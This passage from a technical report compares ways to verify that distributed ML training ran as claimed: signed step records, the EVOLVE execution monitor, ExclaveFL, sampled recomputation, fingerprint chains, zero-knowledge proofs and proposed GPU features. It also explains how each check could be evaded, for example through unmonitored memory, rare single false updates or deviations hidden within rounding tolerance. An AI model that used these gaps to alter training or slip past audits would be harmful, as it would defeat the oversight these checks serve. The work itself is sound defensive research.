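Hashing accounts for most of the added time. If one CPU core hashes 0.8 GB per second, the SHA-256 speed that *snaproot* gives, hashing a 4 GB gradient takes 5 seconds, or half of a 10-second training step. If 16 cores each hash one part and the software then hashes the 16 results together, it takes about 0.3 seconds. Hashing θ takes the same time if it is also 4 GB, so the two hashes together add about 6% to the step unless the worker can overlap them with other work. The batch is much smaller, so hashing it adds little time. Gan and Ghodsi's GPU hashing might be even faster.

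Each record takes only 232 bytes, made up of an 8-byte step number, five 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte signature. A 30-day run with 1,000 workers and 10-second steps produces 259 million records, or about 60 GB. Storing the gradients themselves would take 4 TB per step, so an auditor would normally have to recreate them from checkpoints.

### Proof that a named operation wrote the output

A step record would be much stronger if the signer had evidence that the approved program produced the gradient. Proof of execution is evidence that a named operation ran and that only this operation wrote the reported output. Researchers developed it mostly for microcontrollers, where extra hardware can monitor every write to memory. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam and colleagues extend it to confidential VMs with a software system called EVOLVE,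 which can run on Intel TDX machines.

1. Before deployment, an addition to the compiler replaces the program's memory writes with calls to a monitor. It does the same with indirect calls, in which the program works out which function to call only as it runs. Writes to a function's own local variables stay as they are, because those variables are in a separate part of memory.
2. The build process gives each component a fixed range of memory addresses. Each operation has its own range, and so do the input, the output, the status flags and the monitor.
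3. The VM starts. The TDX module measures the virtual firmware, which contains the monitor, and the firmware measures and loads the program.
4. A user requests an operation. The monitor stores the input and makes the requested operation the only one that may write the output. A library that several operations share counts as part of the requested operation until it finishes.
5. While the operation runs, the monitor checks where each write comes from and where it is going. It blocks any write to the input, the flags or the monitor itself, and any write to the output from another operation. It also checks indirect calls, so that the program can't jump into the monitor's internal functions or run another operation unnoticed.
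6. When the operation returns, the monitor puts the input, the output and four flags into the REPORTDATA field, and requests a hardware-signed report.

The flags record whether the operation began, whether it finished, whether all its writes were allowed, and whether all its indirect calls were allowed. The verifier accepts the output only if all four equal 1.

Suppose the operation were "compute worker 1's gradient", with the output −5. If another program in the VM tried to overwrite the output with 5, the monitor would block the write and set the memory flag to 0. A worker that signed such evidence at every step could no longer present a number written by other code as the computed gradient. A real gradient would not fit in the 64-byte REPORTDATA field, so the field would have to hold a hash of it.

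EVOLVE would still miss some of the attacks described earlier. The monitor's rules protect the input, the output, the flags and the monitor itself, but not the rest of the program's working memory. An intruder who changed a loss mask stored there would probably leave all four flags at 1, because the approved operation would still have written the result. EVOLVE also assumes that nobody can modify code in memory, so it relies on other protections to prevent the change from minus to plus. Because a shared library counts as part of the operation, a library that flips the gradient's sign would be allowed to write the output, and the launch measurements would have to reveal it.

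In the monitor, only the functions that test whether an address is inside a permitted range, and a few similar checks, have machine-checked proofs that they meet their specifications.

### How fast EVOLVE runs, and on what

The prototype ran small classifiers on tabular data, such as measurements of breast tumours. Requests took on average 1.07 times as long with EVOLVE as without it for decision trees, and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The slowdown was largest for one network, which took 3.73 times as long. Decision trees slow down less because they write to memory less often, and each monitored write adds about half a microsecond. A network that does a lot of arithmetic between writes is also affected less, so larger models do not necessarily slow down more. The largest network, at 8.35 MB, took only about 1.3 times as long.

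The largest model of any kind tested was a set of 246 decision trees occupying 29.17 MB. All the tests ran inference, which means using a finished model, on a CPU. If a CPU program wrote a gradient of one billion numbers through this monitor one number at a time, monitoring alone would take 500 seconds. Writing 16 numbers at a time would reduce that to about 31 seconds, which is still as long as three training steps.

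A GPU would do that writing much faster, but EVOLVE's monitor cannot track it. The compiler can add checks only to the CPU program, and the GPU writes to its own memory. NVIDIA's driver also needs an operating-system kernel, while the prototype runs programs directly on the virtual firmware without one. Chantasantitam and colleagues explain that a kernel would control the memory layout, so fixed address ranges would no longer be enough to separate operations. Monitoring the kernel's writes would also add high overhead. They leave both problems to future work.

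### Records that need no secret key in the VM

In *ExclaveFL*, Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) start from a different weakness of the step record, the private key that signs it. They study federated learning, in which several organisations such as banks train a model on their own data and periodically send updates to a central party that combines them. A participant may want to skip a cleaning step or train on less data than it promised.

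If such a participant can read the private key from its own VM's memory, it can send any update over a connection that still appears to come from attested software. Processor designers have struggled to prevent such leaks. Guo and colleagues therefore propose the exclave, an environment whose guarantees hold even if the participant reads everything in the VM's memory. The signing key stays in hardware that no software can read it from, such as the security processor on an AMD chip.

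Each training or data-processing task runs in its own confidential VM. When a task finishes, the hardware signs a record containing the hashes of the task's input, code and output. An auditor links two records when the output of one task is an input of the other. In the one-parameter example, worker 1's record would have the output −5, worker 2's would have −11, and the central party's would have −5 and −11 as inputs and −8 as its output. If the central party left out worker 2, the central party's record would have only one input. If it made up a different number for worker 2, no record would have that number as an output.

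This reduced training throughput by less than 12% compared with an unprotected system. But Guo and colleagues could not test the design exactly as they describe it, because that would require changing AMD's proprietary firmware. Instead, they tested a variant on ordinary SEV-SNP machines in which a virtual TPM signs the records. They consider this variant slightly less secure. A virtual TPM's keys are probably easier to steal than a security processor's.

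The full design would also leave some attacks open. It depends on hardware reports being genuine, and researchers have forged SEV-SNP reports. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that recording a VM's code, inputs and outputs doesn't show which code in the VM wrote the output. Giving every task its own VM limits which other programs could interfere, but an intruder who got into the VM could still overwrite −5 with 5 before the hardware signed it. The 12% figure comes from federated learning, where participants may do a lot of local work between updates. In a run with an all-reduce every 10 seconds, each worker would have to produce a record that often.

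### Rechecking a sample of the steps

Other designs let a verifier trust the worker less by checking some of its results. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the GPU and the company running it may both be dishonest. It aims to show that the company used differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. The training software clips each example's gradient to a maximum size C and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave it out.

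A confidential VM on the CPU supervises the GPU:

1. The GPU computes and clips the gradients and sends their average to the VM, which keeps the official copy of θ.
2. The VM rejects any average larger than C.
3. The VM secretly decides, with a probability of 10%, to check this step. If it does, it puts the check in a queue and lets training continue.
4. The VM reveals the random seed for the noise, and both sides update θ.
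5. Meanwhile, other CPU cores recompute the gradients for the queued steps. The VM signs a certificate for the finished model only if every check passes.

The GPU must send its answer before the VM decides whether to check it, so the GPU can't behave well only when someone is watching. If each step has probability p of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of k false gradients is

1 − (1 − p)^k

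With p = 0.1, the VM has a 99.5% chance of catching a worker that cheats 50 times, but only a 10% chance of catching one that cheats once. The size limit matters for the single cheat because it applies even to steps the VM doesn't check. If C were 10, the VM would reject the value of 15,992 that one worker among 1,000 needed to reverse the average.

The CPU and the GPU round differently, so the VM has to accept small differences, and an attacker who controls the GPU could hide a small change within that allowance at every step. To limit this, the VM adds up the differences on checked steps and aborts the run if the total is too high. When a difference is unusually large, the VM repeats the calculation with 64-bit numbers, and it limits how often it will accept a result that way. For GPT-2, this leaves at most a 5% chance that a run passes with hidden deviations totaling more than 9.5C.

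Ge and colleagues also tested how much a company could gain from a few false gradients. With up to 50 false gradients, the models' accuracy or text-quality scores improved by less than one point on five of the six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the other. These small gains are reassuring if the concern is a company that wants a slightly better model, but the experiments did not test whether a saboteur could insert a backdoor.

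Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also replay a sample of steps, but on the trainer's own GPUs. Their system writes a signed chain of records similar to the step records above. Each record covers a whole update of θ and contains a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the parameters and optimizer state before and after the update. Once a step's results are in, the system may select that step, rerun the same compiled program and compare the results.

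The fingerprint of θ takes less space to store and less computation to hash than θ. The software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix Q and hashes the product. Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and Q is the single column (0.6, 0.8). The product is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If someone changes the second weight to 4.5, the product becomes 5.4 and the hash no longer matches. An attacker can keep the product at 5, for example with the weights (2.2, 4.6), but only by changing both weights. In a large matrix, a change that escapes the fingerprint has to alter many weights at once. Liu and Sharma tried to train such a change into a model with 100 million parameters, and found none that meaningfully altered its behaviour without being detectable.

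The audit replays 1% of the training steps. If 250 poisoned documents that the trainer had not declared each affected a different step, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. A single false update would have only a 1% chance of being replayed. A replay on the same GPU could also repeat a hardware error and so fail to detect it.

### What the sampling designs trust and cost

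Ge and colleagues' verifier has to trust the CPU's confidential VM and its attestation report, so it is exposed to all the weaknesses of current processors. Training Witnesses relies on a less usual safeguard, an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the records, and they call this an engineering assumption. A well-funded trainer would have a strong incentive to break it. For a worker that already has a confidential VM, running the signing program there and including it in the measurements would probably be safer.

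Ge and colleagues tested their system on one GPU with a 64-core VM. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and RoBERTa models with up to roughly 350 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Checking 10% of the steps made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower. Doing all the training inside the VM would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long, according to an estimate based on a few steps.

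If the VM needs about 8.5 times as long as the GPU for each step, checking 10% of the steps keeps it busy about 85% of the time. Checking 15% would take about 128% of the available time, so the GPU would sometimes have to wait, and the slowdown rose to as much as 30.2% at that rate. A worker with eight GPUs and the same CPU could probably check only about 1% of its steps.

Training Witnesses has the larger test. Liu and Sharma trained language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters from scratch on two GPUs, which is still far from 1,000 workers. In their main tests, with 1% of the steps replayed, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The records describe the combined update, so a failed replay wouldn't necessarily identify the worker that caused the failure.

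### Proving every step mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The verifier doesn't have to trust the worker's hardware or software.

For training, the worker first publishes commitments to θ and the batch, which fix their values without disclosing them. It then expresses the step as a list of equations. For one example in the one-parameter model, these are

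e = θx − y, g = 2xe, θ′ = θ − ηg

With θ = 2, x = 2, y = 6 and η = 0.05, the correct values are e = −2, g = −8 and θ′ = 2.4. The worker proves it knows values that match the commitments and satisfy all the equations. If it claims g = 8, the two sides of the second equation differ by 16.

A real model has billions of such equations, too many for the verifier to check one by one, so many proof systems combine them. The verifier picks a random multiplier for each equation, and the worker shows that the errors, each times its multiplier, add up to zero in a finite field of size q. If any equation is wrong, the total is still zero with probability only 1/q. With the toy value q = 101, a cheating worker would succeed about 1% of the time, but real systems use fields so large that the chance is negligible.

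*zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training. It needed special methods for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because proof systems handle additions and multiplications far more easily than comparisons. According to Liu and Sharma, zkDL takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the worker can combine the proofs for separate steps into one certificate for the whole run.

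Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. Ge and colleagues put the overhead for differentially private training at more than 1,000 times the normal computation, even for models with about 10 million parameters. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite 518 to 4,200 times for logistic regression, a much simpler model. If a factor of 1,000 held for a large run, each 10-second step would need 10,000 seconds of proving. A run with 1,000 workers would then need about a million machines to keep up, even if the proving work could be divided perfectly among them.

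Fine-tuning may be more manageable to prove. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step with LoRA. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. These are their own figures, and I would want an independent test before relying on them. Their method also replaces ordinary GPU arithmetic with fixed-point numbers and approximations, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%. The proof covers this modified calculation, so the training run has to use it too.

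A proof would detect wrong gradients caused by a modified driver, an intruder or a faulty chip, because none of these could make a wrong gradient satisfy the equations. It would not detect poisoned examples in the committed dataset. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public proof or the algorithm for checking it essentially contains the training method, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

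| Design | What the verifier must trust | Scale tested | Overhead | Chance of catching one false step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEE-Certified DP | The CPU's confidential VM and its attestation | Fine-tuning of models with up to about 350 million parameters, one GPU | 4.4% to 14.9% more time | 10%, if the error exceeds the tolerance |
| Training Witnesses | A signing program that the trainer cannot forge | Training of models with up to 2 billion parameters, two GPUs | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 1% |
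| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography and the verifier's own software | 10 million parameters for zkDL; LoRA fine-tuning for Akgül and colleagues | Over 1,000 times in some cases; 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step | Nearly 100% |

### What a GPU maker would have to add

None of these designs gives a verifier a hardware-signed statement of which GPU program wrote a gradient, and neither do NVIDIA's current reports. To provide one, the GPU would have to do for its own memory roughly what EVOLVE's monitor does for the CPU's. That would probably take five additions:

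1. Measurement of GPU programs. The GPU's firmware would hash each program before running it and extend a register that the driver cannot reset.
2. A record of how each program ran. The same multiplication program can work on the right matrices or the wrong ones, so the firmware would also have to record the order of the programs and the memory addresses they used.
3. Control over writes. From the start of the calculation until the signature, only the recorded programs could write to the memory that holds the gradient and the intermediate results. The restriction would have to bind the driver, and also other GPUs that can write over NVLink.
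4. Hashes of the inputs and the gradient, taken in GPU memory. The inputs would include the loss mask as well as θ and the batch. The GPU's small security processor is probably too slow to hash gigabytes at every step, so a measured GPU program would have to do it.
5. A signature over the step number, the hashes and a set of status flags like EVOLVE's, with a key that stays in the GPU.

The verifier would also need a reference value for the programs. A training step runs many small GPU programs, but if every step runs the same ones in the same order, only one register value is correct, as with the early boot stages. NVIDIA's software lets a program submit a fixed sequence of GPU operations as a single unit, called a CUDA graph. The GPU could measure the graph once and then record each time it ran. Compiling the GPU programs in advance would make this easier.

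The all-reduce needs the same kind of evidence, because it runs after the worker has computed its gradient and may use its own GPU programs. A separate record could contain hashes of the worker's gradient, the partial sum it received and the partial sum it sent. Without that record, the GPU could correctly sign a gradient value of −5 and the communication library could still add 5 to the total.

With both records, a modified driver could still stop a worker from sending its gradient. But if the driver changed −5 to 5 in the VM's memory, the number would no longer match the GPU's signature.
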